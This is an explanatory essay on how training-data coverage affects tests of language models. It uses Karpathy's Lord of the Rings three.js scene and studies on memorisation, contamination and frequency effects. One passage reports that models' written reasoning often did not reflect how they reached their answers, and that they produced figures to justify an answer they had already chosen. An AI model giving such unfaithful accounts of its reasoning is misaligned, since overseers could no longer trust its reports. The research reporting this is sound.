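# Training-data coverage and tests of generalisation: why Tolkien's novels make poor test subjects and how to choose better ones

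## The Lord of the Rings test and the objection to it

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of text, images and computer code, called its training corpus, and produces text and code. Every training corpus covers some subjects far more than others, with vastly more about Napoleon, for example, than about the mayor of a small town. This makes models hard to test, because a model that does well on a subject that fills thousands of pages of its corpus may have worked the answer out or may be repeating text from the corpus, and the output can look the same either way. In August 2026, an informal test based on J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Lord of the Rings* started an argument about this problem.

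Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and has worked since May 2026 at its rival Anthropic, ran the test. He works on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from its corpus. He described the experiment on the social network X on Saturday, 1 August. He had given Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 the first paragraph of the novel and asked for a rendering in three.js, a programming library for 3D graphics in a web browser. The budget was one million tokens (the words and pieces of words a model reads and writes), which cost about $10. According to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, the model worked for about two hours, wrote 5,500 lines of code, and placed and animated the objects on its own. The audio came from Eleven Labs.

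Karpathy wanted to show that models have outgrown small prompts such as the programmer Simon Willison's request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026) quotes him calling the result "kind of janky but fun". He was impressed that the scene worked at all, since a language model has to give each 3D object its position as a set of numbers and then program all the movement. He also said that a model can build things so specific that nobody would have the patience to make them by hand. InternetUA's *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026) (the title means "clumsy but interesting") reports that he imagined story worlds generated for a single user, who could enter them as a character or a bystander. He also pointed out that Opus 5 cannot natively watch a video or play a game, so it checked its work through many screenshots and missed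 some mistakes.

None of this amounts to a measurement. A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, whereas Karpathy showed one run, which people judged by eye. The Decoder files it under "vibe checks". Results also vary by chance, so a second run might have come out better or worse. Senko Rašić's *Vibecode Benchmarks* comes closer to a real comparison by giving each model the same four small games to make and publishing the results side by side. In July 2026, three of the games cost between $19 and $24 each to make with Opus 5 and took between 40 and 90 minutes each. In September, with its successor, Opus 5.5, they cost $11 to $14 each and took under 50 minutes each. Visitors still have to play the games and judge their quality themselves.

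### The objection

The post drew a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum used mostly by programmers. Many comments were about how bad the scene looked, but the more interesting complaint was about the choice of book. One user pointed out that the training data contains a huge amount of Tolkien, so the test lacks the pelican prompt's one advantage, which was that it asked for something that appeared only tangentially in the training data. This user thought an obscure story would have been better. Another user was harsher, saying that the pelican prompt is open-ended, whereas *The Lord of the Rings* has a "correct" answer, which is to copy the movie.

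Several users thought that Bag End, the house in Karpathy's scene, looked like the one in Peter Jackson's films. Stills, posters and fan art from the three films are all over the internet, and the last film took more than $1.1 billion and won eleven Academy Awards. The opening of the novel names Bag End without describing it, so the paragraph in the prompt cannot have supplied that look. One user checked the likely written sources and found round doors and windows in the prologue, and a hole in a hill with a perfectly round front door in *The Hobbit*, Tolkien's earlier book. The second description could just about suggest the turf dome on the screen. So the house may come from the films or from another book. Either way, it is a remembered appearance, meaning one taken from depictions in the corpus and not derived from the description in the prompt.

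The most telling detail in the scene is the ring that appears at the end, which the supplied paragraph does not mention. A forum user took it as proof that the model was drawing on context from outside the prompt. This seems right, but how much the ring shows depends on the wording of the prompt, which another user looked for and could not find. If Karpathy named the book, the title alone would suggest a ring. The ring is therefore good evidence that the scene contains more than the paragraph does, but weaker evidence of how much of the plot came from the model's training.

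Users also proposed replacing Tolkien with an unpublished book set in a new universe, or with a work that has no film or illustrations. One of these users gave Opus 5 the first page and a half of William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. The model declined to use the text verbatim, citing copyright, but still produced a scene. *Neuromancer* is also famous, so using it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The user who asked for an obscure story conceded to Karpathy that anyone can recognise what footage based on Tolkien is supposed to show. If the story is obscure, somebody has to give viewers a way to check the footage.

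### What a model takes from its corpus

The amount of material on a subject matters because of how models learn. During pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that does come next, and adjusts the model's weights (billions of stored numbers) so that the right token would have been slightly more probable. It repeats this over the whole corpus. Whatever the model keeps from the corpus is in its weights, and it does not look things up in the original text. A sentence that appears ten thousand times therefore adjusts the weights in the same direction ten thousand times, whereas one that appears once makes a single small adjustment. Models that also train on images, as those behind the major chatbots now do, can learn how things look as well as what people have written about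 them.

One respectable view is that this is most of what models do. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), an essay on the statistician Cosma Shalizi's weblog, Three-Toed Sloth, describes them as "a new form of information retrieval", a technology for drawing on what other people have accumulated. On this view, a model should produce a decent rendering of Bag End and a poor one of a house nobody has drawn. If models learn general skills instead, they should render both houses about equally well, provided the text describes both. Karpathy's test can't distinguish between these views because it includes only Bag End.

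Coverage is the amount of material about a subject in the training corpus, including copies, summaries, quotations, pictures and discussion as well as the original. Bag End appears in novels, films, maps and decades of argument, while the house in a self-published novel that sold two hundred copies may appear in a single paragraph. Coverage depends on both the subject and the corpus, so the same subject can have high coverage for one model and low coverage for another.

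Memorisation means storing particular content from the corpus so that the model can reproduce it, either word for word or as facts. For example, a model may be able to complete the Jane Austen sentence that begins "It is a truth universally acknowledged", or it may know the name of her heroine without being able to recite the sentence. High coverage makes both kinds of memorisation more likely but guarantees neither, and researchers can measure how much of Tolkien a given model has stored.

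Generalisation is doing a task correctly on cases that the training corpus does not contain. For example, the corpus contains many additions but probably not 48,317 plus 26,594, so a model that answers 74,911 without a calculator has most likely applied a method. Outsiders can rarely search the corpus of a commercial model, so any claim of generalisation depends on an assumption about what the corpus lacks.

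"Out-of-distribution" means unlike the model's training data in a respect that the tester has to name, though people often use it to mean "new" or "hard". The difference can be small or large. A chess problem on a board ten squares wide is out-of-distribution in the width of the board, but its pieces, rules and notation are familiar. A scene from an unpublished fantasy novel might have a new plot and new place names but ordinary taverns and wizards, so calling the whole scene out-of-distribution would be an overstatement.

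Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or source texts in the training corpus. In an earlier forum thread, HellsMaddy's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the user ck_one described giving that model the first four Harry Potter books, about 733,000 tokens, and asking it to find every spell. It found 49 of the 50 officially documented ones. The test was meant to measure how carefully the model read a very long text. A reply pointed out that the training corpus would surely include whatever reference list ck_one had used for checking. If so, the model could have produced most of the spells without reading the books. The score of 49 could reflect excellent reading, good recall or any mixture of the two.

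### Which claims survive

Defenders of Karpathy's test have a good reply to this. A model may know exactly what Bag End looks like and still have to write the program that builds it, which the films don't contain. One forum user illustrated the difficulty with a viewer who stands at (−2, 3, 5) and looks in the direction (2, 1, −1). The exercise is to work out which of two objects is in front, one at (4, 5, −8) or one at (6, 4, 3). Subtracting the viewer's position from each gives (6, 2, −13) and (8, 1, −2). Multiplying each of these by the viewing direction, component by component, and adding up the results gives 27 for the first object and 19 for the second. Dividing by the length of the direction vector, √6, gives depths of about 11.0 and 7.8, so the second object is nearer. (Whether it hides the first depends on their sizes, since they lie at different angles.) A complex scene takes hundreds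 of such placements, and the model has to get them roughly right in code before it can take a screenshot.

The flaws in the scene support this reply. One viewer complained of windows floating in the air, disconnected from the house. If the model had been reproducing a finished 3D model of Bag End from memory, the windows would presumably have been in the wall. One would expect floating windows from a program that sets its own coordinates and can check them only through screenshots.

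Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the test was supposed to show. The test could have had at least three aims, and the training data's coverage of Tolkien weakens it much more for some aims than for others.

The objection weakens claims about coding skill the least. The scene is evidence that Opus 5 could write a long three.js program that runs, and the novel's fame hardly affects that. The more relevant concern is the training data's coverage of three.js. The library has extensive documentation, and its website offers worked examples that include a Minecraft-like landscape and a simple shooting game. Some users suspected Anthropic of training its models specifically on three.js; others answered that they had got good results from Claude in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and by building raw meshes in Python. A tester who wants to make a claim about graphics programming in general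 should vary the library but can keep the same story. The narrower claim about three.js has held up well. Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, found that Opus 5.5 had improved meaningfully at several things a compelling game needs, including 3D modelling.

The scene is some evidence of spatial construction, the ability to arrange objects in space so that they fit together, but it is weaker evidence than a scene showing a building that nobody had ever pictured. The model can recall that the door is round and set in a hillside with grass growing over the top, which removes much of the problem because it doesn't have to derive the layout from words. It still has to work out the coordinates, unless its training data includes a fan's 3D model of Bag End, which nobody outside Anthropic can rule out.

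The objection most weakens the claim that the model can read an unfamiliar text and work out what it implies. Tolkien's opening mentions Bilbo's "remarkable disappearance and unexpected return", and in the scene Bilbo vanishes and reappears as if by magic. (The phrase is in the chapter's second paragraph, so Karpathy's text may have run a little past the first; neither paragraph mentions a ring.) One forum user called the vanishing a misreading, since the phrase refers to a journey Bilbo made sixty years before. Another defended it as comic literalism, a fair way to take a drily humorous passage if one has only that passage. But later in the same chapter Bilbo does vanish at his birthday party, using a magic ring. The model may have misread the sentence, taken it literally, or remembered the party, and with a text this famous we can't tell which from the scene.

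An obscure subject does not by itself make a good test. If a model fails on a little-known story, it may have reasoned badly, or it may never have learned what a word in the text refers to. And if nobody has a plan of the house in the story, nobody can say whether the model constructed it correctly. The test designer has to start with the claim and work out what an answer could show about it at a given level of coverage. The designer then has to find out how much the model already knows about the subject, and which parts of a drawing or scene it constructed rather than remembered. The next step is to choose a subject. It can be a real one with little coverage and a good text, plan or other record to check the answer against, or an artificial one, made by inventing a world, altering a known text or restricting what a model trains on. The designer also has to separate failures caused by missing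 knowledge from those caused by poor reasoning. Finally, a published test and discussion of its answers can end up in the next training corpus, so the designer has to plan for the subject becoming well covered.

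## How coverage changes what a model's answer shows

Most research on coverage uses short factual questions and simple arithmetic, because researchers can count how often a fact or number appears in a corpus and mark the answers automatically. None of the studies involves a 3D scene, so applying their results to Bag End is an inference. They do measure how much better models perform on subjects that appear often in their training data, which the argument over Karpathy's test left vague.

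### From repetition to recall

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence". Before training on it, the model might give "Florence" a probability of one in a thousand after "Dante was born in", with the rest spread over words such as "Rome", "Italy" and "poverty". The update raises that probability slightly. It also raises it after similar openings, such as "Dante's native city was", because the model uses many of the same weights for both. Training on text about other subjects then changes some of those weights and undoes part of the gain. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to the pre-training data. The probability of each fact rose through many small updates and fell again unless the fact reappeared. If Dante and Florence appear together often enough, "Florence" becomes the most likely next word, and the model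 gives the right answer without working anything out.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives an idea of how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact. The experiment added invented facts to the pre-training data of small models (360 million parameters, or weights) and varied the number of exposures. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Because the facts were invented, the experimenter knows the exact number of exposures, which nobody knows for Dante.

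The variety of training text about a fact matters as well as the quantity. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on one statement repeatedly. The model could learn to recite the new fact this way without being able to apply it or combine it with other facts. Training for eight times as long didn't help, but training on 24 different questions and restatements narrowed the gap in accuracy to 5.4 percentage points. For a famous novel, the corpus holds many copies of the same sentences, which help a model recite them, and decades of summary and argument in other words, which help it use what they say.

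A correct answer can therefore come from recall, from a general procedure, or from both. Naming Dante's birthplace takes recall, and adding two five-digit numbers probably takes a procedure. A model can use both to work out whether Dante was alive in 1300, by recalling that he lived from 1265 to 1321 and then comparing the dates. Most interesting tests, including Karpathy's, also combine the two.

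Even a word-for-word match with the corpus does not prove recall. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of a model completing "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The full sentence may be in the corpus, but John Doe is such a common placeholder that a model could produce it without having stored that sentence. Their test divides the probability of an ending after its own opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. In an invented example, an ending with a probability of 0.6 after its own opening and 0.3 after random ones has a ratio of 2, so it is mostly a common ending. If the second probability were one in a million, the ratio would be 600,000, and the model would almost certainly have stored the link. On the largest Llama and OPT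 models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an older criterion counted as memorised failed this stricter test.

### Counting documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), is the standard early study of how coverage affects a model's answers to factual questions. For each trivia question, they counted the documents in several open models' training corpora that mention both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The count is a rough measure, since only a third of the 300 such documents they sampled contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. Even so, accuracy rose steadily with the count in every model they tested.

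Researchers usually describe the relation with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy = a + b log10(n)

Here n is the number of relevant documents, a is the accuracy at one document, and b is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in n. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly at about 10 relevant documents and a little over 55% at about 10,000. Since log10(10) is 1 and log10(10,000) is 4, b is (0.55 − 0.25) / (4 − 1), or 0.10, and a is 0.25 − 0.10, or 0.15. The line predicts 45% at 1,000 documents. Doubling the number of documents adds about three percentage points from any starting point, so going from 10 documents to 20 raises accuracy as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

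Two points always fit a line, so this example illustrates the formula but does not test it. The formula also fails at the extremes, since it has no value at zero documents and predicts more than 100% accuracy beyond about 300 million. It also describes only average accuracy. BLOOM got a quarter of the questions right at ten documents and nearly half of them wrong at ten thousand, so the document count does not reliably predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

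Kandpal and colleagues had good evidence that coverage itself affects accuracy, and that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on them. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those that had had few. Finally, when they put a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer into the prompt, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. A test that supplies all the facts in its prompt should therefore depend much less on coverage.

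The document counts for the same questions agreed closely across five open corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 means that two lists are in the same order). A subject that is rare in one large collection of web text is therefore probably rare in others, which helps anyone who can't search a commercial corpus.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, brought the size of the model into the relation. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked whether the references existed and were relevant. Their measure of coverage was S, the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. For 16 of the models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted an S-shaped curve, which unlike a straight line cannot go below 0 or above 1:

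quality = σ(1.48 log10(P) + 0.46 log10(S) − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the number of parameters in billions. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the curve gives a score of about 0.81 on climate change, which has some 1.2 million works, and about 0.35 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it gives about 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on school dropout. Size and coverage together explain 60% of the variation in scores.

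The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout, but this contrast may overstate the effect of coverage. Across all 24 topics, coverage barely correlated with the model's scores, which Smith and colleagues attribute to its getting nearly everything right. The study is correlational and covers only references. Smith co-founded the service that checked them, though the other four authors compared its verdicts with human ones and found 94% agreement.

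A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another small model gave the surname Smith to authors in all 24 topics. When these models lacked a particular reference, they gave something common instead. A tester should expect a similar failure on an obscure story, where a model that can't work out what the house looks like may well draw the most similar famous one.

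### Numbers, names and comparisons

Coverage affects reasoning as well as factual recall, so a tester can't avoid the problem by asking for reasoning instead. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, multiply numbers below 100 by the numbers from 1 to 50, and they counted how often each number occurred in its training corpus. Given two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the products right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth. It did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. On addition problems, it scored 88% overall, and the gap between the most and least frequent tenths was 17 points.

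A model that had fully learned to multiply would do equally well with common and rare numbers. However, the frequent numbers probably include many round ones, and 20 is easier to multiply by than 23 regardless of frequency, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. The effect also almost vanished when the task was converting decades to years, which requires only adding a zero. GPT-J had apparently learned that procedure properly. GPT-J is small by current standards, and a 2026 model may not show the same gap. The study is still a good reason to check whether performance on a supposed reasoning task varies with how familiar the material is.

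A model may have stored a fact but fail to produce it when the question uses another name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with 14,672 facts from Wikidata, a public database. They used Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send a reader from "NYT" to "The New York Times", to ask about the same person or thing under different names. When asked for occupations, one model answered that David Guetta was a DJ but that Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, was an actor. The model also got a footballer's sport right only when the question used his nickname. All 13 models were inconsistent to some degree. They handled changes of spelling and punctuation well, but did much worse with pseudonyms and abbreviations.

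The researchers then separated how often the corpus mentions a thing under any name from how often it uses the particular name in the question. For standard names, the total mattered and the name's own frequency added almost nothing. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the total had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy after allowing for the name's own frequency, while the name's own frequency had a correlation of −0.01 after allowing for the total. For alternative names, both counts often mattered. So material about a person under one name helps a model answer questions that use another, but the transfer is incomplete. The correlations are small, and the counts could not predict a particular answer with confidence.

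A model can also be right because it used a shortcut, rather than because it recalled the answer or followed a sound procedure. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked the same models for the lengths. The models often got the comparison wrong even when the lengths they gave were accurate enough to settle it. To find out why, the researchers balanced the questions so that the larger thing was the more popular one in half of them and came first in half. The order of the two names had the strongest effect. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model tended to choose. Popularity had a smaller effect, which appeared at every model size. Models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times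 as likely to be right when the larger thing was also the more popular one.

The largest models in the study, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own figures, especially when those figures were accurate. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points, but the written reasoning did not always reflect how the model reached its answer. In many of the examples the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

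In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to judge which country is larger. They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with a little practice material, and checked at regular intervals which strategy best predicted the model's choices. At first the model picked the country it had seen more often, later it picked by position in the question, and finally it picked the larger country. It never reached the last stage without enough practice material. It did reach it when practice material made up 0.1% of the training data, and at 1% it skipped the middle stage. When the researchers reselected the text to even out how often each country appeared, the early preference for common countries weakened and the model learned the real comparison sooner. This is causal evidence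 because they changed the data themselves, though the reselected text may also have differed in other ways.

The same order mostly held in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained only on natural text. At the earliest available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter version, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more famous item is usually the wrong answer. When comparing countries by area, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never got past the position stage, but the 13-billion and 32-billion versions did.

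This shortcut is awkward for a tester because it often works. Larger countries tend to get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 between area and mentions on logarithmic scales. A model that has learned only which countries people write about most will therefore put many of the areas in the right order. Chan and colleagues found that their small models still slightly preferred common names at the end of training, even after learning to compare properly.

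### Whole benchmarks

Coverage can also affect the score on an entire benchmark, even if none of its questions is in the corpus. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, trained models of 400 million to about 3 billion parameters on four corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. They wanted to know whether a model does better when its corpus uses words in roughly the same proportions as the benchmark. Their measure of the mismatch is

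H = −Σ P_eval(w) log P_pre(w)

where the sum runs over all words w, P_eval(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P_pre(w) is the same share in the corpus. A word such as "photosynthesis" adds a lot to H if the benchmark uses it often and the corpus rarely does. The measure ignores the order of the words, so it contains nothing about grammar or meaning.

The mismatch measure, H, predicted scores surprisingly well. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, a 1.33-billion-parameter model scored 66% after training on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages with an H of 11.19. It scored 63% with another corpus at 11.55, and 55% with C4, a more general web corpus, at 11.65. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of everyday scenes, C4 had both the lowest H and the highest score, so FineWeb-Edu wasn't simply the better corpus. Each corpus contained about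 99.9% of the benchmark's words, so they differed little in vocabulary. Training on more text from the same corpus also raised scores while leaving H unchanged, as expected if the number of exposures itself matters.

Some tests did not fit the pattern. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the corpus with the closest match in words gave the worst score, 61% against about 80% for the others. The measure also did not explain results on mathematical word problems or on languages other than English. In these tasks, the particular words matter less than how they combine.

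Word proportions vary with subject matter, so FineWeb-Edu may help with science questions because it contains more science, not because of its vocabulary as such. The study's main comparison uses only three corpora, which can be ranked in six ways, so a perfect match on one benchmark would happen by chance one time in six, and the benchmarks are not independent of each other. The models are also very small. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the 1.33-billion-parameter models scored between 23% and 26%, when guessing gives 25%, so their ranking there means little. It is unknown whether word overlap still predicts anything for models that are hundreds of times larger and have had further training in reasoning.

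Even so, the study gives another reason not to call an unpublished story out-of-distribution just because its plot is new. A story in ordinary English will have a very low H.

### When the prompt contradicts the corpus

So far the model has had only what it learned in training to rely on. In many tests, including Karpathy's, it also gets a text. If the text contradicts a well-known fact, the model has to follow one or the other, and which one matters to anyone planning to test a model on an edited version of a famous book.

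Fouilhé, Asher and Muller studied this in *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), using 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They repeated and extended a 2023 experiment by Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They paired each of 218 countries with many false capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added smaller sets about athletes, authors, companies and languages.

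When the prompt contained a false statement, the models still gave the memorised answer 30% of the time on average for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for the founders of companies. A low figure may mean that a model never learned the fact. Even with no false statement in the prompt, the older and smaller models couldn't correctly say who wrote any of the books, so on that subject they seemed to defer to the text mostly because they didn't know the answers. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53).

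As expected, 17 of the 31 models kept to the true capital more often for countries that people write about a lot. The effect disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, and this text may have mentioned even obscure countries often enough for the model to store their capitals firmly. Or the researchers' measure of frequency, taken from general word counts, may not reflect how often the countries appear in Qwen3's training data. If the first explanation is right, test designers can't rely on their own sense of what is obscure, because a model trained on that much text may have learned such subjects well.

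The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than frequency. In a plain question-and-answer format, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 never gave the memorised capital. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the name of the country, the model gave the memorised capital 95% of the time, even though the prompt still contained the same false statement. A single prompt therefore can't establish that a model relies on the text it is given or ignores it.

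All 31 models followed the prompt more often when it contained a fluent passage of about 120 tokens developing the false claim, rather than just the bare statement. The median increase was 19 percentage points. This suggests that a model will follow the facts of a story more reliably if the story develops them consistently than if it is a famous story with one detail changed. However, the experiment allowed only ten tokens of output and no reasoning beforehand, so it is weak evidence of how a model would behave when working on a scene for two hours.

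*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) studies a problem closer to Karpathy's. Three models labelled texts about public figures. When a text contradicted what the models had learned, they were still more than 96% accurate on three of the four attributes. The study focuses mainly on texts that don't contain the answer. It measures how much more often a model gives the answer that matches its memory when the text uses the real name instead of an invented one. Any difference must come from the name, since the text gives no other clue.

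Tolkien's opening names Bag End without describing it, which leaves this kind of gap, so a round green door contradicts nothing in the prompt. A model could follow the paragraph exactly and still take the whole appearance of the house from its training. Checking the scene for contradictions with the text will not show where those details came from.

### Procedures learned from the corpus

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence against a conclusion the findings so far might suggest, that models mostly repeat what is common. The researchers looked for the training documents behind particular answers from two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope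 of a line, or solving an equation for x.

Ideally one would delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. With millions of documents this is impossible, so the researchers estimated the result with a formula from statistics:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

In this formula, ∇L describes how training on the document changes the weights, and ∇f describes which changes in the weights would make the model's answer more probable. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains each weight. (This H is unrelated to the measure of word overlap.) A document scores highly if training on it changes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable. The researchers scored 5 million documents from the corpus this way for every question.

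The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to do that kind of problem, in formulas or in code. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others too, although the numbers were different, whereas each factual question depended on its own set of documents.

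We would expect this if the models had learned a method for slopes but looked up facts one at a time. However, the study covers only 80 questions, and the researchers deliberately chose kinds of mathematics in which the models already got at least 80% right. The 5 million documents are only a sample of the corpus, and the influence scores rely on several approximations. The study shows that models of this size can learn a reusable procedure for school mathematics, but not that they use one whenever they reason.

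*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained first on abstract, structured data with no real-world content, and only then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training made the later training more effective, and what the models gained from it complemented what they learned from the ordinary data. So abstract data can teach a model something useful for handling information, which would be hard to explain if the model learned only facts and phrases.

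These findings are compatible with the frequency effects in GPT-J. A half-learned procedure can work better on familiar numbers, and Chan and colleagues watched models move from shortcuts to a real comparison during a single training run. But a model also needs relevant training data to learn a procedure. The influential documents for questions about slopes were themselves about slopes, and code was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents for all the mathematical questions. In Karpathy's test, the equivalent documents are the many programs that place objects at coordinates. The model may have learned from them a general way to put a window in a wall, which it could use for a house that nobody has ever drawn. An unfamiliar house would test whether it can do that, but not whether it can build a scene without having seen plenty of similar code.

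### What a single answer can show

We can calculate how coverage changes the strength of the evidence a correct answer provides. Let r be the chance that a model gets a question right without reasoning, whether by recall, by a shortcut or by luck. Let g be the chance that a model with the relevant skill works out the answer when those other routes fail. A model without the skill is right with probability r, and a model with the skill is right with probability r + (1 − r)g. The second probability divided by the first measures how strongly a correct answer supports the view that the model has the skill.

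Suppose a skilled model can work out 80% of the answers it doesn't recall (g = 0.8), and an unskilled model can work out none. On a famous subject, both might recall 90% of the answers (r = 0.9), so the skilled model is right 98% of the time and the unskilled one 90%. The ratio is about 1.1, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of skill. On an obscure subject, both might recall only 5% (r = 0.05), so the skilled model is right 81% of the time and the unskilled one 5%. The ratio is then about 16, which makes a correct answer strong evidence of skill.

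In this simple calculation, coverage makes a right answer less informative but leaves a wrong answer as informative as before. A model without the skill is wrong with probability 1 − r, and a model with it is wrong with probability (1 − r)(1 − g). The first probability divided by the second is 1 / (1 − g), or 5, whatever the value of r. In practice, wrong answers on obscure subjects are often less informative, because an unknown word in the text lowers g, and the tester may not notice.

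The level of coverage therefore doesn't prove whether a model recalled its answer or reasoned. The value of r can also differ between parts of an answer, so it makes sense to estimate it separately for each part. It must be close to 1 for the round door of Bag End, but it is probably close to 0 for the exact position of a window in three.js coordinates. Document counts give only averages, not values for a particular model and question, so a tester has to estimate r by questioning the model itself.

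## Measuring how well a model already knows a subject

In the last section, r stood for the chance that a model gets an answer right without reasoning. A tester can estimate r in several ways, from a few minutes with a search engine to several hours of computing. These methods measure different things, so a novel that looks obscure by one may look familiar by another. It makes sense to start with the quickest, since an obviously famous subject needs no further checks.

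### Counting mentions

The quickest check is to search the web for the subject's name and for a few exact phrases from the text. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, did this with phrases from 571 works of fiction. They drew ten passages from each book, took a ten-word string from each passage, and counted exact matches on Google and Bing and in two open corpora, C4 and the Pile. Strings from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* averaged 2,590 Google results, compared with 279 for *Anne of Green Gables* and 41 for *A Game of Thrones*.

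They then tested how well GPT-4 had memorised each book by removing characters' names from passages and having the model fill them in, and compared its scores with the counts. For books from before 1928, which are out of copyright in the United States, the rank correlation between Google results and GPT-4's score was 0.74. For later books it was 0.37. *The Hunger Games* had 92 results per string, a third as many as *Anne of Green Gables*, but GPT-4 scored almost as high on it (48% against 54%).

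A large count is therefore a good reason to reject a subject, but a modern book with a small count may still be well covered, because search engines miss some of what models train on. Chang and colleagues mention Books3, a collection of whole books within the Pile, and quotations in journals that search engines don't index. For books still in copyright, many of the matches they found were on Goodreads, where readers post quotations, and on study sites such as CourseHero, Quizlet and LitCharts. A novel that schools assign therefore probably has more coverage than you would expect from its sales. A tester should also look for study guides and fan wikis, and for pictures if the test involves a drawing or a scene.

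An index of an open corpus gives a more reliable count, because the text is fixed and the tester can find out which models trained on it. Infini-gram, a free public index, takes seconds to count how many times a string of words appears in corpora such as the Pile and C4.

Exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and other names for the same thing, and it counts unrelated things that share a name. A novel set in a house called The Grange would seem well covered because many other houses have that name. Reading 20 or 30 of the results guards against such false matches. Even an accurate count measures only how much text exists, and the trivia questions in the last section showed that more text means better recall only on average.

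### Asking questions without the book

A closed-book quiz tests the model itself. The tester asks questions about the subject with no source text in the prompt and web search switched off. The model's answers cost very little, and most of the expense is the time of someone who knows the subject well enough to write the questions and mark the answers.

WoFBench, a quiz from 2026, is a good reason to measure a model's knowledge even when a subject seems obscure. In *Introducing and Deprecating WoFBench*, Kaufman tested three models on *Wings of Fire*, Tui T. Sutherland's series of children's fantasy novels about dragons. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 17 questions and was told to make them as hard as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro scored 16.3. An 11-year-old fan in Kaufman's household scored 14.7.

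The write-up is partly a joke, and the quiz has flaws. A model can write good questions only about things it knows, so the questions probably favoured the models. Kaufman also checked some answers by asking Gemini, and doesn't say whether the models could search the web. But the result is hard to dismiss altogether. Many adults have never heard of *Wings of Fire* and would have guessed that a model knew little about it, but children buy the books in large numbers and fans discuss them at length online. A tester's unfamiliarity with a subject is therefore weak evidence that the training data covers it poorly.

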